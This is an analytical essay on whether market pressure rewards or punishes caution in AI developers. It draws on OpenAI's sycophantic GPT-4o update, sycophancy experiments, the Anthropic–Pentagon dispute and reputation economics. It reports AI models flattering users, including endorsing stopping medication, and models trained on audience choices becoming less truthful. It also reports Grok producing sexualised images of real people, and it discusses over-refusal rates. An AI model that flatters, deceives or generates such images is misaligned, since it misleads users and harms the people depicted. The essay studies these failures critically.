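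Before release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The company says these users seemed to like the update. According to the New York Times interviews, engineers had built many candidate versions, and one known internally as HH stood out in the tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired a company to track usage in early 2023, a step that was controversial inside OpenAI. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure.

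The two sources differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers objected. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI decided to launch the model. Its ratings were good, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

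OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying replies, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

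OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to the New York Times, it was a late-March update called GG, one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback was only partly conservative optimisation, because OpenAI gave up the return visits that HH had brought in but didn't go back far enough to remove the flattery.

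The most vocal users thus objected to behaviour that test users had favoured. An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose flattery makes 95% of users one percentage point more likely to return the next day and the other 5% ten points less likely. The average return rate rises by 0.45 points and the flattering version wins the test, even though one user in 20 strongly dislikes it. If those users include journalists and programmers with large audiences, the company will hear mainly from them. Publicity may also have made the flattery easier to notice, because people who compare screenshots discover that the chatbot praises everybody, while someone who reads only their own conversation can take the praise at face value. A short test also can't show whether users tire of praise. OpenAI has not published the test results, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations mattered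 most.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. If it keeps the second promise, it will sometimes give up measurable gains because its staff have a bad feeling about a model. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and nobody outside the company had verified them.

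### GPT-5, "Code Orange" and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team that included psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

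Some users found GPT-5 cold and told OpenAI that they felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

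That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death suits.

The memo shows that the head of ChatGPT believed the safer model was losing the company users. It doesn't show that caution was the reason, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, OpenAI had withdrawn the old model with little warning, and Google was improving quickly. User totals don't settle the question either. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, the New York Times put the number at 800 million that autumn, and it reached 900 million by February 2026. ChatGPT kept growing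 during the flattery scandal and the complaints about coldness, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that it missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests which users were harmed by the extra use. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a symptom of their difficulties as well as a cause. Either way, the people at greatest risk were also the least likely to stop using it, like the regular users in Spence's example, so a developer that watches its daily numbers would hardly notice the harm to them.

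In December 2025 Altman went further and declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings such as LMArena's. Tangermann expected this to make the models more sycophantic, which is possible, but a company can also use such signals to find wrong or confusing answers.

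The Journal's story, in a passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, also explains that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly any better on internal tests of science or reasoning. In terms of the worked curve, OpenAI had found a proxy that customers rewarded directly, whether or not the model became more capable. Meanwhile, more capable models may have become worse at attracting people. An employee told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, that every big upgrade used to bring a surge in usage, and some staff had noticed a worrying change in how users responded to improvements.

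GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for a few more months. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the admirers were not satisfied, partly because they found the newer model cold. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), they were still campaigning in October, when one proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it. Other companies could still build on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down the remaining general-purpose versions there on 14 January 2027.

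The 0.1% figure is only a rough guide to how many people were attached to the model. If OpenAI had 800 million users, 0.1% is 800,000 people a day. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so the model's users made up a larger share of paying customers than of all users. If one user in 20 paid, they were about 2% of subscribers. That is enough to matter to a company worried about cancellations, but small beside the 5% increase in daily users that Turley wanted.

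Their protests are also an unreliable measure of the demand for flattery. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that when OpenAI set a retirement date for that much later model in November 2026, its fans called the change painful and the replacement inferior. Some of the anger in each case probably comes from losing something familiar. Companionship is also not what most people want from a chatbot. For *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), researchers asked 1,989 Americans to choose between hypothetical chatbots for five purposes. Practical uses such as administrative help ranked highest and romance lowest, although the researchers estimate that embarrassment leads people to understate their interest in the more personal uses.

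### How much flattery people want

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from that of everything else that changes when a company replaces a model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who is to blame. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

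The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and the conflict, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

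| Rating, flattering compared with critical | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

The 13% is a change in the average rating, equal to between 0.6 and 0.8 of a point. It doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back, and the experiment didn't observe whether anybody did. The experiments show that people prefer a supportive chatbot to one instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable. A cautious developer would sell a chatbot that sometimes agreed, sometimes disagreed and usually saw two sides, so the experiments probably exaggerate what the developer would lose by being frank.

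*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people. It reports that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. The Decoder notes that participants were no less influenced when they knew the reply came from an AI, or when it was written in a neutral, machine-like style. In the earlier version, participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. They liked what they read, but they mistook it for an impartial opinion. Telling people that a chatbot is a machine doesn't correct that mistake, but warning them that it tends to agree with everyone might, and the researchers suggest testing such warnings.

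*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that economists commonly study, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. Participants then made their final choice.

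The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with having no chatbot, talking to it brought people with opposing initial leanings closer together, shrinking the gap between them by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot seems to have supplied enough useful information and neglected arguments to outweigh its bias. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the effect but still didn't drive people apart compared with having no chatbot.

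Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. The researchers suggest that developers may already supply roughly the amount of validation that users like best.

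The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred typical flattery to harsh criticism, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people also preferred it to exaggerated flattery. Demand may therefore rise with flattery up to a point and fall beyond it, with today's models near the peak. If so, a modest step towards frankness would reduce demand only slightly, because demand changes slowly near its peak. For example, if the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, moving three steps away loses nine times as much demand as moving one. Neither experiment tested the small step that a cautious developer would consider.

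The tasks were different too, so Conlon and Schwardmann's results are only partly reassuring. A person choosing investments for money wants to get the answer right, while a person describing a fight with a partner may want support. OpenAI's A/B tests covered ordinary use of every kind, and users in them preferred the more flattering version, at least for a short time.

### Training a model to win customers, votes and attention

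Flattery appeals to the person using the chatbot, but when a company uses a model to write for an audience, it has to please people who often can't check what they read. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Each model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred and, in one method, on the audience's comments as well.

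The researchers then tested the trained models against the originals on new material, and a second AI checked the messages for falsehoods. These are the results for the method that included the comments.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Messages with falsehoods, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
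| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. The audience chose the more appealing message, and invented details often make a message more appealing.

The paper's summary can make the effects look larger than they are, because it gives percentage changes from very low starting points. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, or about 32 more posts out of 1,024. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches. The summary also pairs that 14% with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

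Success and dishonesty did not always go together. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won barely any more customers, so a company would have taken on the risk for almost no gain. The results support the limited conclusion that training on an audience's choices can make a model less truthful, and that the company will not see this in its sales figures.

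El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests the simulated customers were a fair guide to what sells. But the participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. Real customers also receive the product, and they can return it or leave a bad review if the description was false. Voters and social media users rarely get such clear evidence that a story was false, and they have little reason to look for it when the story harms somebody else.

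### When competition serves users well

Competing developers might still serve users well if their biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this is true. For example, a doctor might consult several AI advisers, each made by a different drug company. Each adviser's goal is partly to help the patient recover and partly to get the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug. The average of these goals matches the doctor's, even though no single adviser's does, because the preferences for different companies' drugs cancel out.

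The general condition is that the user's goal must be close to a weighted sum of the providers' goals:

user's goal ≈ w₁ × provider 1's goal + w₂ × provider 2's goal + … + a constant,

where no weight is negative. Each goal is a number for every combination of the user's action and the true state of the world. The model also assumes that each provider commits to a way of conducting conversations, much as a company releases a fixed model, and that the user knows how each one behaves and responds as well as possible.

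Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, competition among the biased providers does too, in every equilibrium. If the user were doing worse than they could, the weighted sum of the providers' goals would also be lower than it could be. At least one provider would then be worse off than if the user knew the best action, and it could gain by revealing more. They also prove that the result holds approximately for users who report their beliefs honestly and sometimes make mistakes. If the user instead evaluates all the providers and then deals with only the best one, competition still gives the user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned model would, with no further assumptions about the information involved.

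The argument fails for a bias that all providers share. Suppose a user should apologise to a friend, and apologising is worth 0.6 to the user while refusing is worth 0.4. If every provider gains more when the user refuses, because a user who feels vindicated comes back, then every weighted sum of the providers' goals also favours refusing. No choice of weights can bring the sum closer than 0.1 to the user's goal for both actions. No provider would gain by being frank, so the step in the proof that relies on one provider departing from the others no longer works.

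Flattery appears to be a shared bias. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, from companies in the United States, China and France, endorsed users' actions more often than people did. Shared training methods would explain this, since most developers train their models on human ratings of some kind. Collina and colleagues support their premise with experiments on AI-generated preferences, in which a combination of up to 100 models came much closer to a target than the best single model. In their main test, however, they created the models by rewording the prompt that defined the target, so the models' errors were likely to scatter around that target. They found similar results with real opinion polls, but opinions on public questions differ from a shared habit of agreeing with the user.

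In principle, a single critical provider could be enough to restore the condition. If most providers lean 0.3 towards agreement and one leans 0.1 towards criticism, weights of one quarter and three quarters cancel the two biases exactly. But the theory also assumes that users judge each provider by how well their decisions turn out. If they judge it by how the conversation felt, as participants did when they rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly, they will prefer the provider that flatters them to their taste, and the critical provider will have few customers.

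### Refusals that users are right to dislike

Users who dislike caution are sometimes right, because some of what they dislike is over-refusal. A developer that reduces over-refusal can earn more without giving up any safety. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they misunderstood the context. It said the new models were significantly less likely to refuse harmless requests that were close to the limits of what was allowed.

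OpenAI changed its training method for the same reason when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. This works badly for questions whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses, such as which household chemicals react with each other. Under the newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The model can explain which products to keep apart, and why, without giving instructions for producing a toxic gas. OpenAI reported that the method improved both helpfulness and safety. GPT-5 was less cautious than its predecessors in that it refused less bluntly, but more cautious in that it flattered less.

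In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". It said that it was working on a version for adults with more freedom of choice, and that it had introduced age prediction to identify users under 18. Removing needless refusals leaves the safety rules unchanged, while a version for adults permits material that the company used to withhold. Users are likely to welcome both changes, so their approval can't show which one a company has made.

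The market puts pressure on both justified and needless refusals. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, and refuses 50 of the harmless ones and 8 of the harmful ones. About 86% of its refusals are then mistakes, so users who complain about refusals are usually right. The developer can respond by training the model to understand requests better, which removes many of the 50 mistaken refusals and keeps the 8 justified ones. It can also make the model more willing to answer, which is cheaper but removes some of both. If the developer measures only complaints, the two approaches may look equally successful. To tell them apart, it must also measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. Few customers will ask for that figure, because refusing those requests mostly protects other people.

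## When a reputation is worth protecting

A developer whose customers prefer the less cautious model today may still choose caution if it expects to lose those customers when the harm comes to light. The profit it would lose with them is the term F in the profit accounts. Economists worked out around 1980 when such a loss is large enough to keep a firm careful.

### The reputation condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court enforces the promise. They chose assumptions that favour buyers. Customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them in this period loses them all by the next. Even then, a firm whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it can sell a low-quality product at the high-quality price for one period and has no future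 profits to lose. The firm stays honest only if trusted quality sells at a premium and the future premiums it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

To put this in numbers, suppose a developer earns a margin m in every period in which buyers trust it. It values a dollar in the next period at d dollars today, where d is less than 1 (and no longer stands for drift, as it did in the worked curve). Its future margins are then worth

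dm + d²m + d³m + … = dm/(1 − d).

Cutting caution for one period brings an extra gain g, perhaps from an earlier release or higher usage. With probability q, buyers discover what the developer did and stop trusting it, and the future margins are gone. The developer therefore stays cautious if

g ≤ q × dm/(1 − d).

The same limit applies to a developer that plans to cut caution in every period until buyers find out, because the gain and the risk both repeat.

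| Margin per period (m) | Weight on the next period (d) | Chance of discovery (q) | Largest gain the developer will pass up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

In the first row, the developer resists any gain smaller than 4.5 periods' margin. If the chance of discovery drops to 5%, a gain of half a period's margin is enough to tempt it. The last row shows that impatience has almost the same effect.

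A premium attracts competitors, who would normally undercut it. Klein and Leffler argued that buyers won't trust a price too low to keep a firm honest. Firms therefore compete by spending on things that keep their value only while customers trust them, such as a brand, and the premium becomes the return on that spending. An asset that a firm can sell or rent out after losing its customers gives it much less reason to stay honest. Much of an AI developer's investment goes into assets like this, such as data centres, which it can rent to someone else. Particle News reports that Anthropic rents a large data centre tied to the operations of Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor.

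Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980 working paper, published in a journal in 1983) calculates how large the premium must be. If buyers always notice poor quality after one period, the required premium is the interest rate multiplied by the money a firm saves by supplying the lowest quality. If they notice only with some probability each period, it is that amount divided by the probability.

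In the earlier lemons example, a cautious model cost $14 a month per user and a careless one $8, and informed users valued them at $20 and $10. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the developer needs a monthly premium of 6 cents over cost to stay cautious if users are certain to notice carelessness within a month. If users have a 5% chance of noticing each month, it needs $1.20. If the chance is 1.5%, it needs $4, which brings the price to $18. Users then gain $2 a month from the cautious model, the same as from the careless one sold at cost. If discovery is any less likely, the premium needed to keep the developer careful is large enough that users would be better off buying the careless model at cost.

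### What weakens the condition in AI

The chance of discovery, q, is low for many of the qualities that matter, since users rarely recognise flattery or see the refusals that prevent harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper considers these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the legal thresholds for reporting are high. The increase could mean that q is rising, or only that more people use AI and more goes wrong. Nobody publishes q for a given developer, which is the share of its own failures that customers hear about and blame on it.

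Buyers can also take longer to discover a cut. If they learn of it after five periods instead of one, the limit of 45 falls to about 30, and a developer that continues the cut in the meantime collects the gain several times. Even after customers find out, many may stay. ChatGPT kept growing although users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. If only a fifth of customers leave, the limit is a fifth as high.

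Switching costs, such as the work of moving a company's software to another model, let a developer earn a larger margin, which gives it more to lose, but they also keep customers from leaving after a scandal. With the values in the table's first row, if locked-in customers bring a margin of 10 and a fifth of them would leave, the limit is 9. If easy switching cuts the margin to 4 but four fifths would leave, the limit is 14.4. Easy switching gives the stronger incentive here, although a price war that eliminated the margin would leave no incentive.

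Free users may bring no margin to protect. A developer with 100 users might have five who pay, bringing in $12 a month each after costs, and 95 who don't, costing it 50 cents a month each. Its total monthly margin is $12.50, and a scandal that drove away only free users would increase it. Developers still value free users, because some subscribe later, advertisers may pay to reach them and investors watch the total number of users. But a company protecting this month's profit will worry mainly about the five who pay.

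Models also have short commercial lives. The weight d has to include both interest and the chance that the developer still has the customer in the next period. In the $14 example, if users have a 5% chance each month of leaving for an unrelated reason, such as a competitor's better model, the lowest workable chance of discovery rises from 1.5% a month to about 9.5%. A company's name outlasts its models, which helps if buyers carry their opinion of one model over to the next instead of choosing afresh from the latest ranking.

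### A reputation shared with competitors

If buyers can't tell which developer was careless, they may distrust all of them. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; final version 1996), Tirole studied groups whose members' records are only partly visible to outsiders, who therefore judge each member partly by how the group has behaved. In his main example, a brief rise in corruption becomes permanent. People who took part have damaged records and so have less reason to be honest. Newcomers can't prove they are different, so honesty gains them little and they become corrupt too. A crackdown reverses this only if it lasts long enough for outsiders' suspicion to fade.

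Suppose there are five equal AI developers and a scandal at one costs each of the five 20% of its future margins. With the values in the table's first row, a developer that cuts caution risks an expected loss of 9 for itself and 45 for the industry, so it will cut caution for a gain of 10. Restraint is also worth less to a developer when its competitors are careless. If each of the other four has a 5% chance per period of a scandal that destroys trust in all five, a careful developer's limit falls from 45 to about 14, because it may lose its margins however careful it is.

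Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this idea to an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Each developer would bear only part of the damage that such an accident would do to the industry's reputation, so each does too little to prevent it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but the point about shared damage doesn't depend on that proposal. It holds only if buyers treat developers alike, because otherwise a scandal at one company may send customers to another.

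### Share prices after recalls and AI failures

Share prices offer a way to measure what a reputation is worth. If a company's market value falls by more than the direct cost of a failure, investors may expect it to lose future customers as well. An event study estimates this fall by comparing the share price after the news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference is called an abnormal return.

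In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used this method on recalls of drugs and cars. They found that shareholders lost much more than it cost to destroy or repair the defective products. Competitors' shareholders lost money too, as we would expect if the companies shared a reputation. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected problems in the car data and found little evidence that recalls hurt shareholders of the carmakers involved or their competitors. They did not re-examine the drug recalls. Drug buyers can rarely judge safety for themselves, so they may learn more from a recall, though the difference between the industries could have other causes.

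The research on AI incidents is thinner. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger fall, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04%. It covers only five American firms, so abnormal returns of about −53% at two of them would produce that average even if the other three had none. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, and firms already in trouble may be more prone to failures.

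The same study found that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. This is a small loss for any one company but can be large in total. If the firm at fault makes up 1% of the industry's value, its own 21% fall destroys about 0.21% of that value, and the other firms together lose more than half that amount. But an industry's shares often move by more than 0.13% in three days for no particular reason, so five incidents are weak evidence of a shared reputation.

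Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution about the AI findings, which might shrink with further statistical corrections. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, used data from 2012 to 2022 and corrected for share prices becoming more volatile around an incident and for different companies' shares moving together. With both corrections, it found no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market, unlike earlier studies.

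When an AI product makes a mistake, investors may be reacting to doubts about the company's technical ability as well as to its carelessness. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error about a telescope. By comparison, *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) connects Alphabet's fall with criticism of its technical readiness in AI. Investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind. A company can respond to that worry by testing more carefully or by releasing better models sooner, and releasing sooner may mean less caution.

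Anthropic and xAI, the companies in the two cases below, were both privately owned in early 2026, so no event study can cover them in that period. The evidence has to come from their usage and revenue instead.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When negotiations failed in early 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under an authority that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon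 Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes as normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

This dispute was about terms of use, not how hard to optimise a model, so it falls outside the definition of conservative optimisation. It is still relevant to the reputation condition, because Anthropic gave up a customer to keep a safety commitment that other customers could see. The contract was a small sacrifice. Particle News puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion, so the $200 million would have been 1.4% of a year's revenue even if the Pentagon had spent it all in one year. The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could deter customers that sell to the government.

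The designation reduced Anthropic's military sales substantially, but not immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Up to a third may therefore still have depended on them three months after the designation, which suggests that switching costs slow even a customer determined to leave. MeriTalk explained that after the first court rulings in the spring, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government, and that defence contractors had to avoid Claude only in their work for the Pentagon.

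Some business customers hesitated as well. Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* quotes a remark that companies had put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic because of the designation. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. The company was suing the government at the time and had reason to stress the harm, but Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the appeals court also thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm".

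Consumer interest in Claude, by contrast, rose. TechCrunch reported, citing data from the research firm Sensor Tower, that Claude's app was just outside the top 100 in Apple's American store at the end of January and reached first place on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and on 28 February Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before. Some people evidently chose between developers because of the dispute. However, Claude had already been in the top 20 for most of February, during a large advertising campaign. Download rank is also a poor measure of revenue, since most people who download a chatbot use it for free.

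Total revenue doesn't show much harm. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed for a stock market listing in June. The refusal may have gained more customers than it lost, but demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute. Particle News also reports that demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power, which could hide lost sales. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its product can lose one customer and sell the same capacity to the next, so Anthropic could have lost the billions it says it lost and still grown rapidly.

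The courts have divided over the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

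The majority's reasoning exposes a complication missing from Klein and Leffler's model, in which all buyers agree on what good quality is and a firm therefore has one reputation. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's restrictions as a fault that made the product less reliable, while some consumers saw them as a reason to download it. The same act can raise a developer's margin with one group and lower it with another, and the net effect depends on how much each group spends. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings.

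It is also unclear whether profit was the motive. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its listing, and has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Its managers might have refused even if they had expected to lose money.

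### Customers who reward leniency

Reputation encourages caution only if the customers a company wants to keep are the people whom caution protects. They are different people in the market for vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which requires drivers to have their cars tested at private garages. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the tests protect everybody nearby who breathes the exhaust. In 2013 Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published a study of 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. They found that garages with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

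The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing cheating directly, so unmeasured differences between the cars could explain some of the pattern. The finding about lost customers supports their interpretation, because it shows what a strict garage stood to lose. In the condition, the future margin dm/(1 − d) now rewards the garage for cutting caution, and only the risk of a state penalty deters it. The state also limits the price of a test, so garages have less room to compete on price and more reason to compete on leniency. Developers of free chatbots are in a similar position, since they can't attract users by lowering the price further.

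The image tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the closest parallel among AI products. In late December 2025 xAI made it easy to edit pictures on X, its social network, by instructing Grok. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued unsuccessfully in 2023, checked a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is hostile to X, and the total depends on what it counted as sexualised, but even a fraction of that total would be large.

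Discovery took only days because the pictures appeared in public, so q in the condition was close to 1. Yet this didn't threaten xAI's margin in the way Klein and Leffler describe. The people who asked for the images had got what they wanted, and most of the people shown in them had no contract with xAI to cancel, although some were X users who could leave the network. xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government complained that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The restriction also left the tool with users whose subscriptions xAI would not want to lose.

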